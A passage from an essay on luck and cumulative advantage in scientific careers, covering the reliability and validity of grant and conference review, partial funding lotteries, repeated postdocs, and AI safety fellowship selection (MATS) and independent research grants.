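Most papers gained hardly any extra citations, but those from the year before the appointment gained an average of 24 over ten years. The comparison papers averaged 68 citations in total, and a gain of 24 would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The gain was larger for papers in less prestigious journals or on newer topics, and for younger or less eminent scientists, so prestige seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge a paper by.

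This design has no cutoff, so it depends on how well the papers match. The match is weakest for papers published a few months before the appointment, where the effect appears, because their citation records are short. Two such papers can look equal when one is better, and the institute's expert judges may have recognized the better one.

### Narrow failures at the NIH

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found what looks like the opposite of cumulative advantage. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01, the standard NIH grant, with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

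Among scientists who stayed active in the NIH system, those who had missed out on a grant published about as many papers as the winners, and more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They did this with about $290,000 less NIH money each.

But narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the near misses who stayed would look better even if failure had improved nobody. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better, so the team concluded that failure itself seemed to improve the people who persevered.

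Traag and colleagues used a simulation to show why this test can mislead. The same problem appears in a simpler example, where 100 winners and 100 near misses both have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100. Twenty winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, so the other 80 still average 50. The 30 weakest near misses leave, so the other 70 average 65. Removing the ten weakest remaining winners leaves 70 people in each group but raises the winners' average to only about 56. The near misses still look better, even though nobody's ability has changed.

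In the data from the six funders, near misses who applied again had also published more highly cited work in the meantime, with 6.4 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.9 times for winners who applied again. When Traag and colleagues included the people who never applied again, the two groups' later papers were cited about equally often. Dropout therefore seems to explain the near misses' higher citations better than improvement does. Wang and colleagues did find that the near misses and winners who stayed had similar records before the decision, which counts somewhat against this. But people may have decided whether to stay after seeing how their next few papers went.

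Even if failure did improve the people who persisted, the NIH result wouldn't contradict the Dutch one. Bol and colleagues measured funding for everyone near the line, including people who stopped applying, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the papers of those who stayed. A rejection can make people less likely to continue, even if those who do continue produce excellent work. Someone who has just missed a grant can take encouragement from their record, but it doesn't show that the rejection will help.

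### Where professors trained

Cumulative advantage may also help explain why a few universities train most professors. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and 13.8% had trained at Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison or Stanford.

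Differences in university size don't fully explain this imbalance. It also grows after hiring, because professors who trained at universities that produce few faculty are nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year.

Prestigious universities may admit stronger students or train them better. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* (Miuccio, Liu and colleagues, 2017) argues that graduates of these universities can be heavily over-represented among professors even if hiring is fair. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution and 1 in 100 graduates of ordinary universities is good enough to become a professor. If graduates of prestigious universities are 0.8 standard deviations better on average, about 6 in 100 of them will meet the same standard. Hiring records alone can't show how much of the real imbalance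 comes from ability and how much from the university's name.

### How one placement leads to another in AI safety

The employers that MATS Research interviewed relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate and on endorsements from people they trusted. A newcomer can hardly have either without first getting a place somewhere. If two equally promising people apply for a mentor's last place, the one who gets it spends twelve weeks with someone whose opinion employers may respect. Good work there can lead to a funded extension, a publication and more colleagues who can vouch for them. If both apply for the same job a year later, the one who was turned down may have none of these, even after working just as hard alone.

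Who gives the endorsement also matters. The interviews suggested that evaluations from known AI safety researchers carry a lot of weight, while ordinary academic references carry little because professors praise all their students. A capable student whose supervisor works outside the field therefore starts at a disadvantage. If Azoulay and colleagues' results apply to hiring, a well-known mentor's name will help newcomers most, since employers know little else about them.

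But employers have good reason to use these references. Working with someone for twelve weeks can reveal whether they notice their own mistakes or need constant guidance, which is hard to learn from an interview. Suppose half the applicants near a fellowship's cutoff would make good hires, and mentors judge their fellows correctly 80% of the time. A fellow from this group with an endorsement has an 80% chance of being good, while someone who narrowly missed the fellowship has a 50% chance, so the employer should prefer the fellow. Yet before the fellowship both were equally likely to be good, and the applicant who missed it would have been just as likely to earn an endorsement.

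An accurate endorsement can therefore still favor someone who was lucky in an earlier selection. Rayleigh's committee learned only the author's name, but an employer can learn something new about a candidate from a mentor's report. Ignoring such reports would make hiring less accurate, so it would be better to give more people a chance to earn one, perhaps through the four-week work trials that some interviewees suggested. A placement can also hurt a candidate's prospects. In the example, a fellow whose mentor declines to endorse them has only a 20% chance of being good, so an employer would rather hire the person who never got in.

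People who narrowly miss an AI safety fellowship can often apply again within months. If they do, cumulative advantage should be weaker. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, and fellowships could easily do the same.

A cutoff study could show how much a place at MATS helps, which a placement rate can't. It would compare waitlisted applicants who got in when someone else dropped out with those next on the list who didn't. MATS mentors rank applicants separately, so the comparison would have to be within each mentor's list. Researchers would need to follow everyone for several years, including people who left the field, to avoid the dropout problem in the NIH study.

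If 65% of the people who got in found safety jobs and 50% of the others did, a study would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it would probably have to combine several cohorts or programs. Researchers could also have experts rate recent work from both groups without knowing who had been a fellow. If former fellows got more jobs but their work was no better, endorsements and contacts would be a more likely explanation than what the fellowship taught them.

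## How unreliable selection is

A lucky early win can shape a career only if luck can affect who is selected. How much it can do so depends on the selection's reliability, which is how far independent judges of the same application agree, and its validity, which is how well a selection score predicts later performance. Low reliability limits validity, since a score that changes with the judge can't predict much about the applicant, but high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because judges can share a mistake.

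### Judging the same work twice

In a classic 1981 test of grant review, Cole, Cole and Simon took 150 proposals recently decided by the National Science Foundation, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. About four new reviewers rated each proposal. Their ratings would have reversed the foundation's decision in a quarter of cases, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on which reviewers are assigned to it.

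Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that the "reversals" are only a dramatic way of presenting the correlation between the old and new average ratings, which was between 0.60 and 0.66. The arithmetic supports this, since if ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 is enough to put about 29% of proposals in opposite halves of the two rankings. But the 25% figure understates the role of luck at most funders, which reject far more than half of the proposals they receive. With the same correlation and money for only 10% of proposals, a second panel would reject about 60% of the first panel's choices.

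Conference review is similarly inconsistent, and it affects newcomers to AI safety because published papers help them get into PhD programs. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23% of 882 papers in 2021. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, about 23%, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

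*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also disagreed on how many weaknesses should lower an application's score by a point. Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still disagreed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels.

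All 25 of those applications had won NIH funding, however, which makes agreement look worse than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications:

reliability = variance in merit ÷ (variance in merit + variance in reviewers' errors)

Suppose merit has a variance of 100 across all applications and an individual reviewer's errors have a variance of 200. Reliability is then 100/300, or 0.33. If merit has a variance of only 25 among the funded applications, reliability within that group falls to 25/225, or 0.11, even though reviewers are as accurate as before.

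Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that this happens with real scores. They used a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications and all 72 applications to a smaller biomedical program, and estimated reliability above 0.6 across the full range of applications. When they kept only the better applications, estimates of zero became quite likely. They conclude that Pier and colleagues' estimate of zero is not evidence that review is arbitrary. That's right for the process as a whole, but the lower figure is more relevant to an applicant near the cutoff, who is competing against other good applications.

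Reviewers seem to be better at recognizing weak work than at choosing among strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap would appear even if reviewers scored at random, because when few applications score high enough to be funded, two reviewers would agree mostly on rejections.

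### How many reviewers it would take

The largest recent study puts a price on better reliability. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. A standard formula connects the two. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has

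k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.25, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach that threshold. Few funders could find that many reviewers or pay for their time.

Replacing harsh reviewers wouldn't help much either. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing all strictness and leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reviewer and application. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.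 Perhaps specialists notice more things worth arguing about. Harnad had made a similar point in defense of peer review, arguing that experts who weigh a method's strengths differently may both be reasoning well. Even then, a rejection is partly luck if it depends on which expert read the proposal.

### Whether better scores lead to better research

The main evidence that grant review is valid is Li and Agha's 2015 study of 137,215 standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Science in the Classroom reprints the study with explanations as *Does peer review choose the best science?* Li and Agha compared grants scored by the same kind of panel in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, career stage and university. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) produced about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer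 patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers must therefore have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. The probability that a randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than a randomly chosen grant from the rest was 0.54. This measure, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

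The two results are more compatible than the titles suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, so a difference of that size would explain well under 1% of the variation. It is worth having for an agency that funds thousands of grants, but almost unnoticeable in any one of them. An agency can therefore be right to trust its scores a little, even if an applicant reasonably feels that the result was close to a lottery.

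The scores may also be informative mainly at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants in the best 2% earned significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such difference further down. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that panels can recognize the top 2% and the weak applications but can't rank those in between, where most funding decisions fall. It adds that panels might agree about the top 2% because the applicants are famous. Li and Agha's adjustments for past success make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

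Both analyses cover only funded grants, which understates validity for the same reason that it understates reliability. Including rejected proposals wouldn't simply fix this, because the money itself produces papers, so a comparison of winners with losers would credit reviewers with the effect of the grant. Statisticians can estimate what has been lost. If scores correlate r with later performance among all applicants, then among the funded the correlation is about

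r·u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

where u is the spread of scores among the funded divided by the spread among everyone. For the top fifth of a normal distribution, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 therefore shrinks to 0.26, and the share of variation explained falls from 25% to 7%.

By the reverse calculation, NIH scores that explain 1% of the variation in citations among the top fifth of applicants would have a correlation of about 0.2 with citations among all applicants, explaining 4% of the variation. This is only a rough guide because citations are so uneven, and they are a poor measure of scientific value anyway. But including rejected proposals probably wouldn't show NIH scores to be strong predictors.

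### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Much less is known about selection in AI safety, and most of the evidence comes from one source. MATS (2026) is a website, dated May 10, with 31 analyses of applications to the fellowship. It names no author or publisher, but it is almost certainly an internal evaluation, because it uses MATS's application records and mentors' confidential ratings and recommends changes for the autumn round. Some of its written conclusions are stronger than its tables support.

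The summer 2026 round was the first in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
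| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut came before any mentor read the applications. A language model graded applicants' materials, and for experimental research MATS combined the grades into a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score predicted whether a mentor would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.82 for experimental work and 0.71 across all research areas. The 0.82 is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could have ranked them. Among finalists for experimental work, who did reach mentors, the AUC was 0.68. This means that a randomly chosen finalist whom a mentor ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked finalist about two times in three.

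The MATS AUC of 0.68 isn't comparable to the NIH's 0.54. Fang and colleagues tested whether scores predicted what scientists went on to produce, while the MATS figure measures how well a score predicted another judge's opinion of the same application, which is closer to reliability than to validity.

Mentors also differed. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the rankings of 25 mentors or teams, and the correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88. Most of these rankings contain ten people or fewer, so a wide spread would be likely even if every mentor had used the same criteria. Some of this variation is probably sensible, since a mathematician and someone who tests chatbots for dangerous abilities need different help. Unlike a grant applicant, a person whom one mentor turns down may be a good choice for another.

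In MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 19% of the finalists whose composites were in the lowest tenth, 7% of those in the next tenth and 30% of those in the third, compared with 38% in the highest. These figures don't support the site's recommendation to reject finalists below about the 30th or 40th percentile because mentors almost never rank them. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked. Some of those 32 may have reached the mentors by special routes, but losing a quarter of the people mentors wanted seems a large sacrifice for a shorter reading list.

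### Whether MATS's scores predict good work

A better check of validity needs some measure of performance. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes a group of mentors who share applicants and set their own five-hour research engineering test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite with the scores of the 87 people who completed that test, and reports a correlation of 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26).

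This failure to find a link is weaker than evidence that there is none, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. The earlier calculation showed that if only the top fifth of applicants took the test, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would shrink to 0.26, the upper end of the interval. The result makes a very accurate composite unlikely, but a moderately useful one is still quite possible.

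Mentors' ratings of their fellows at work are closer to what MATS cares about. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application features explained 7.7%, 33.9% and 26.4% of the variation in these ratings in three earlier cohorts. The text beside these figures states that the share was below 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three.

Even the correct figures are probably too high. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and in groups that small, features will explain some of the variation by chance. The first model seems to have used five features and the later ones nine. If so, features unrelated to performance would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. The usual statistical correction lowers the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. However, the ratings cover only people who were admitted, and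 the features would probably explain more of the variation among all applicants.

The ratings are hardly objective either. Mentors had chosen many of the fellows they rated. They were supposed to assess four separate qualities, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single general impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in all four, so a fellow whom the mentor liked tended to score well on everything.

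Selection can also hide the value of a good test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores on a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but were unrelated to mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The site calls this robust evidence against the test and advises MATS to drop it or rely on it less.

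Another possible explanation is that MATS had already used coding scores to choose the fellows. Suppose coding and research sense matter equally, and a program admits people whose two scores add up to about 10. One fellow has 7 for coding and 3 for research sense, while another has 3 and 7. They do equally good work, so coding scores are unrelated to performance among fellows, even though the program would have admitted weaker applicants if it had ignored those scores. MATS could find out which explanation is right by admitting a few applicants without looking at their coding scores.

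### What a correlation of 0.5 means for applicants

Nobody knows how well MATS's whole process measures merit, but a correlation of 0.5 between an applicant's final score and their true merit is a reasonable guess. That is also the most a single review with a reliability of 0.25, typical of the Norwegian funders, could achieve, because the correlation between one review and the average opinion of an unlimited number of reviewers is the square root of the review's reliability.

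Suppose that merit and scores both follow a normal distribution, that their correlation is 0.5, and that a program admits the 126 highest-scoring applicants out of 2,203, or the top 5.7%. How many of the 126 applicants with the most merit get in?

The cutoff for the top 5.7% is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. For an applicant whose merit is m standard deviations above the mean, the score has an average of 0.5·m and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. An applicant at the cutoff for merit, with m = 1.58, has an expected score of 0.79 and about an 18% chance of getting in. An applicant with m = 2.77, who would be among the best half-dozen, has an expected score of 1.38 and about a 41% chance. The average chance for the 126 best applicants is about 26%, so the program admits about 32 of them and rejects the other 94.

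The program still does much better than a lottery, which would admit about seven of the best 126 applicants. Its fellows are on average one standard deviation better than the typical applicant, half the margin that perfect selection would achieve. A funder could reasonably be satisfied with that.

The same numbers are more encouraging for a rejected applicant, because a rejection barely changes the chance of being among the best 126. For a random applicant, that chance is 5.7% before applying and 4.5% (94 out of 2,077) after a rejection. Even a much better selection process, with a correlation of 0.7, would turn away about 60% of the best 126.

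### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the applications near the cutoff, a funder could choose among them by lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak applications and sometimes pick a few outstanding ones to fund outright, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Two of the scientists who did the NIH reanalysis argued for such a system in *Research Funding* (2016). Reviewers would save the hours they now spend on distinctions they can't make reliably, and the draw, at least, would not be affected by bias or an applicant's fame.

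Several funders have tried lotteries. By 2015, New Zealand's Health Research Council was using one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to its scheme for risky research in 2017. The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots between tied proposals since 2021, and the British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022.

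The evaluations deal more with applicants than with the research, and they don't establish whether lotteries fund better or worse science. In a survey of New Zealand applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% accepted a lottery and 37% opposed it. Support was higher among people who had won. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, so it seems to save reviewers' time rather than applicants'. The British Academy reported that a wider range of researchers applied after its trial began, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of that the lottery caused.

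The strongest argument against lotteries is that they discard information in the scores, even if that information is weak. Suppose an agency can fund 10% of applications. If it follows the scores, its grants have an average percentile of 5, and if it draws lots among the top 20%, the average is 10. Fang and colleagues found that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so the lottery would lose 48 citations per grant. Li and Agha's adjusted estimate implies a loss of about 8%, or some 20 citations. Funding the top 2% outright and drawing lots among the rest of the top 20% would avoid much of the loss, if the scores are informative mainly in the top 2%. A lottery may also attract more applications, each with a smaller chance of funding. A funder that wants better judgments could instead pay for more reviewers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven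 research* points to a different remedy: if agencies could fund more than the top 20%, their inability to rank applications within that group would matter less.

An AI safety fellowship could use a lottery more easily at some stages than at others. Mentors spend twelve weeks with the person they choose, and few would accept someone chosen at random. But MATS has kept central evaluation for its later rounds, and someone has to decide which applications mentors will read. Near that cutoff, a lottery would do little harm and would keep applicants from treating a one-point difference in a language model's grade as a measure of their ability.

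It would also allow a cleaner study than the waitlist comparison in the previous section, because chance alone would decide which borderline applicants went forward. MATS could follow both groups to learn whether its scores measure anything that matters.

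## Repeated short-term posts and grants

Scientists who fail to get a permanent post rarely leave research right away. Many take another temporary job and apply again the next year. The argument from precedent relies on the assumption that they wait a long time and are worse off for it.

Short-term posts become a problem when a person takes one after another because no permanent post has come. Holding several short contracts is not a problem in itself. A hospital doctor in training may also have a series of them, but each builds on the last and the series ends in a qualification. A freelance researcher who turns down permanent jobs to keep choosing their own research topics can stop whenever they accept one. A postdoc on a third contract who wanted to become an assistant professor after the first has no permanent offer to accept and doesn't know when the series will end.

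*Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) defined a postdoc as a nonrenewable job of several years that prepares people for independent research. Of 162 mathematicians who left such jobs, 25% went to tenure-track posts in departments that award doctorates, and 22% went to another postdoc. A rule against renewal stops a department from keeping the same postdoc indefinitely, but the postdoc can still sign a new contract elsewhere.

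Very long sequences of postdocs seem to be rare. *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025) found that eight people, or 7% of those who had held more than one postdoc, had spent 7 to 18 years in them. One respondent had applied for the same fellowships several times in the five years after the PhD.

### Which postdocs become faculty

In *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, Duan, Memon and colleagues (2024) matched publication records with online CVs to follow 45,572 careers in all disciplines over 25 years. After their postdocs, 41% of these people left academia and the rest became faculty. These odds look much better than those in earlier sections, partly because the study included only people who went from a PhD to a postdoc and then to either a faculty post or a job outside academia. It left out anyone still in a postdoc, so the 41% isn't a new postdoc's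 chance of having to leave.

People who published faster as postdocs than they had as PhD students were more likely to stay in academia, whatever their starting rate. So were people who had a "hit", a paper among the 5% most cited in its field in some year before their first faculty job. A hit during the postdoc mattered more than one during the PhD.

Duan and colleagues suggest that some postdocs get a project that doesn't work. If so, one unlucky assignment could end an academic career. But a postdoc who has already decided to join a company has little reason to finish another paper, which would produce the same pattern.

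### What the years cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Kahn and Ginther's *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (2017), which used national surveys of 10,402 people who earned biomedical PhDs in the United States between 1980 and 2010. Those who started in a postdoc spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years as postdocs. This average did not rise over the long term, contrary to common belief.

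Ten years after the PhD, 27.4% of the former postdocs with jobs held tenured or tenure-track research posts. Among the most recent graduates in that comparison, the share was 21%. The others had earned considerably less than people in the same sector who had skipped the postdoc:

| Sector ten years after the PhD | Earnings lost over 15 years | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $239,970 | 21% |
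| Government and nonprofits | $161,142 | 17% |
| University research off the tenure track | $128,297 | 17% |

Low pay during the postdoc accounts for much of the lost earnings. In 2013 dollars, median pay in the first four years was $44,724 for people who started in postdocs and $73,662 for those who went straight to work. Over 4.5 years, the difference adds up to about $130,000. The loss is larger in industry because former postdocs also started their industry jobs on lower pay and took years to catch up.

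These figures make the gamble look worse than it did for the chemists discussed earlier, for whom a professorship had to be worth about $400,000 more than the alternative. Suppose 100 biomedical PhDs take postdocs instead of industry jobs, 21 become professors, and the other 79 each lose $240,000. For the group to break even, each professor would have to end up about $900,000 better off than in industry, or $30,000 a year over 30 years. Some people would value the work that highly, but that is a high value to place on academic freedom.

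The pay gap doesn't seem to arise because weaker scientists take postdocs, since those who took them tended to come from better departments and had finished their PhDs faster. A better explanation, from Diethorn and Marschke's *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (2023), is that postdocs train people for different work from what they later do in industry. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly did basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry did. Former postdocs earned 16% less in industry, where the work differed most from their training, but 16% more in university research jobs off the tenure track. Kahn and Ginther had found that former postdocs earned less in those university jobs too, because they grouped people by the job they held ten years after the PhD instead of the job they held each year.

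In an earlier version, *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (2021), Diethorn and Marschke found that most of the salary penalties disappeared when they counted postdoc years as schooling instead of work experience. Someone with five years in industry after a postdoc earned about as much as someone with five years in industry and no postdoc, but reached that salary several years later. That delay is a loss for a new graduate choosing between the two routes, even if the postdoc doesn't harm anyone's skills.

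Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, studied 135,599 science and engineering PhDs and found that each postdoc year was associated with about $3,700 less in annual earnings. At that rate, a second three-year postdoc would mean earning about $11,000 less a year. Cheng also found that postdocs help people stay in research, though not necessarily on the tenure track.

The benefit of a longer postdoc is harder to measure. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites research in which longer postdocs were not associated with better academic jobs. But candidates who get faculty posts quickly have short postdocs, so long postdocs would look unhelpful even if each extra year improved a person's chances.

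### How bad luck alone can end a career

Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues, in *Persistence and uncertainty in the academic career* (2012), built a model in which short contracts end the careers of people who are as good as everyone else. In their simulation, 1,000 equally able scientists compete for 1,000 papers in each of 100 periods. A scientist's chance of getting a paper depends on an appraisal of their record:

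wᵢ(t) = Σₖ nᵢ(t − k) · e^(−ck)

chance of getting a given paper = wᵢ^π ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ^π

Here nᵢ(t − k) is the number of papers scientist i published k periods ago, and c measures how quickly old work stops counting. The exponent π sets how strongly a better record raises the chance of new opportunities. With π = 1, a scientist with twice another's appraisal has twice the chance.

If c = 0, every past paper counts equally, which represents a tenure system. If c = 1, a paper counts for 0.37 after one period, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three, which represents a system of short contracts where people have to keep producing results.

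Luck affects who publishes because papers arrive at random. Even if each of the 1,000 papers were equally likely to go to any scientist, about 37% of the scientists would get none in a given period.

Suppose two scientists each publish one paper per period for ten periods. Then one publishes nothing for two periods while the other continues as before. With c = 0, the unlucky scientist's appraisal is 10 and the other's is 12, so the unlucky scientist's chance of getting the next paper is 17% lower. With c = 1, it is 86% lower. A third period without a paper is now much more likely, and it would reduce the chance further.

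A career in the model ends with the scientist's last paper. With π = 1 and c = 0, only 10% of careers ended before 94% of the maximum length. With c = 1, a quarter ended within the first 2% of that length, and a few scientists who had been lucky early on published most of the papers.

The model exaggerates what happens to real postdocs because it assumes that people on short contracts are judged only on their recent work. A search committee can read a candidate's whole publication list, even for a one-year job. Petersen and colleagues showed that real output fluctuates a good deal from year to year, but their data came from 200 highly cited physicists and 100 assistant professors, all of whom had survived the early competition. The model gives good reason to think that bad luck could end careers this way, but it doesn't show how many careers have ended because of it.

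### Grants for independent AI safety research

People who can't find a job in AI safety sometimes apply for a personal grant and do research on their own. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was an important source of these grants. It gave away donors' money on the advice of fund managers, many of whom worked in the field. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. That averages a little over $42,000 per grant, though many grants went to organizations or to work on other risks.

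Some researchers lived on these grants for years. According to the grant report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the LTFF had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and collaborators produced well-regarded work on finding understandable features inside language models. The report doesn't cover whether Smith chose to work independently or wanted a job and couldn't get one.

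The chance of getting a grant also depended on the fund's finances. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*), but only 19.3% over the next 11 months. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund had raised its standard because money was short. A researcher could therefore lose their income because donors had given less, even if their work was as good as the year before.

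Short grants increase this risk. Suppose a good researcher has an 80% chance of renewal each time, and each decision is independent. On six-month grants, the researcher needs five renewals to stay funded for three years and has a 33% chance of getting them all. On one-year grants, the researcher needs two and has a 64% chance. The 80% is illustrative because the LTFF's reports don't include a separate success rate for renewals.

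The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) explains that its managers wanted to do other work and that many more funders now support AI safety. Some of the fund's grants, including grants to individuals, had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is for existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding platform that also accepts individuals.

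Another $0.9 million went to start the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. Individuals can apply at any time, but Lundin writes that the fund puts more emphasis on founders and new projects because the field has many programs for developing people and too few organizations that can employ them. The fund may therefore be less willing to keep renewing the same person's stipend, but if the new organizations succeed, they will create the jobs that independent researchers are waiting for.

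Coefficient Giving's grants are mostly for people changing careers. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers degrees, unpaid internships and periods of independent study, and its examples of independent study and career exploration last from three months to a year. Applicants have to explain how the grant would help them enter a useful career. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for a few weeks, while still making the final decisions itself.

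Coefficient Giving's published stories show how a short grant can work well. Bryce Cai received three to six months of support, used it to do an internship at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and then got a full-time job there. Cai estimated that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Cecil Abungu received two grants, the first for a year of research on AI governance and the second for a PhD at Cambridge. Because the second grant paid for a qualification, it advanced Abungu's career rather than just prolonging the wait for a job. Coefficient Giving chose these stories, so they don't show how often its grants lead to jobs.

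### Postdocs and independent grants compared

| | Repeated postdocs | Repeated independent grants |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $44,724 a year in biomedicine (2013 dollars) | $80,000 a year in Smith's case, but nothing between grants |
| Supervision | A principal investigator | None, unless the researcher arranges it |
| Credential | Papers and references, on top of a PhD | Published work, often without a research degree |
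| Length | 4.5 years on average in biomedicine | Often 3 to 12 months per grant |
| Visa and benefits | Universities can sponsor visas, and benefits vary | Usually neither a work visa nor an employer's benefits |

The difference in pay is smaller than it looks. The postdoc figure would be over $60,000 in today's money, and grant recipients usually have to pay for health insurance and retirement savings out of their stipends. Still, AI safety grants don't depend on very low pay the way postdoc positions do.

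The lack of supervision is probably the most serious disadvantage for a beginner. Someone working alone can spend six months on a question that an experienced researcher would have rejected in an afternoon. They may also finish without a reference from anyone who has watched them work, the kind of evidence AI safety employers trust most. If the project fails, they may have nothing to show for it, whereas a postdoc whose project fails still has a PhD.

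Visas can keep people in postdocs. Kahn and Ginther found that graduates on temporary visas were 8.1 percentage points more likely than similar American citizens to start a postdoc. A foreign postdoc whose right to stay depends on having a job has a strong reason to accept another contract. A personal grant doesn't tie researchers to an employer in this way, but it usually can't get them into the country where most of the jobs are. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country, so some people can avoid the problem by working in their home country.

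### How often fellows do another fellowship

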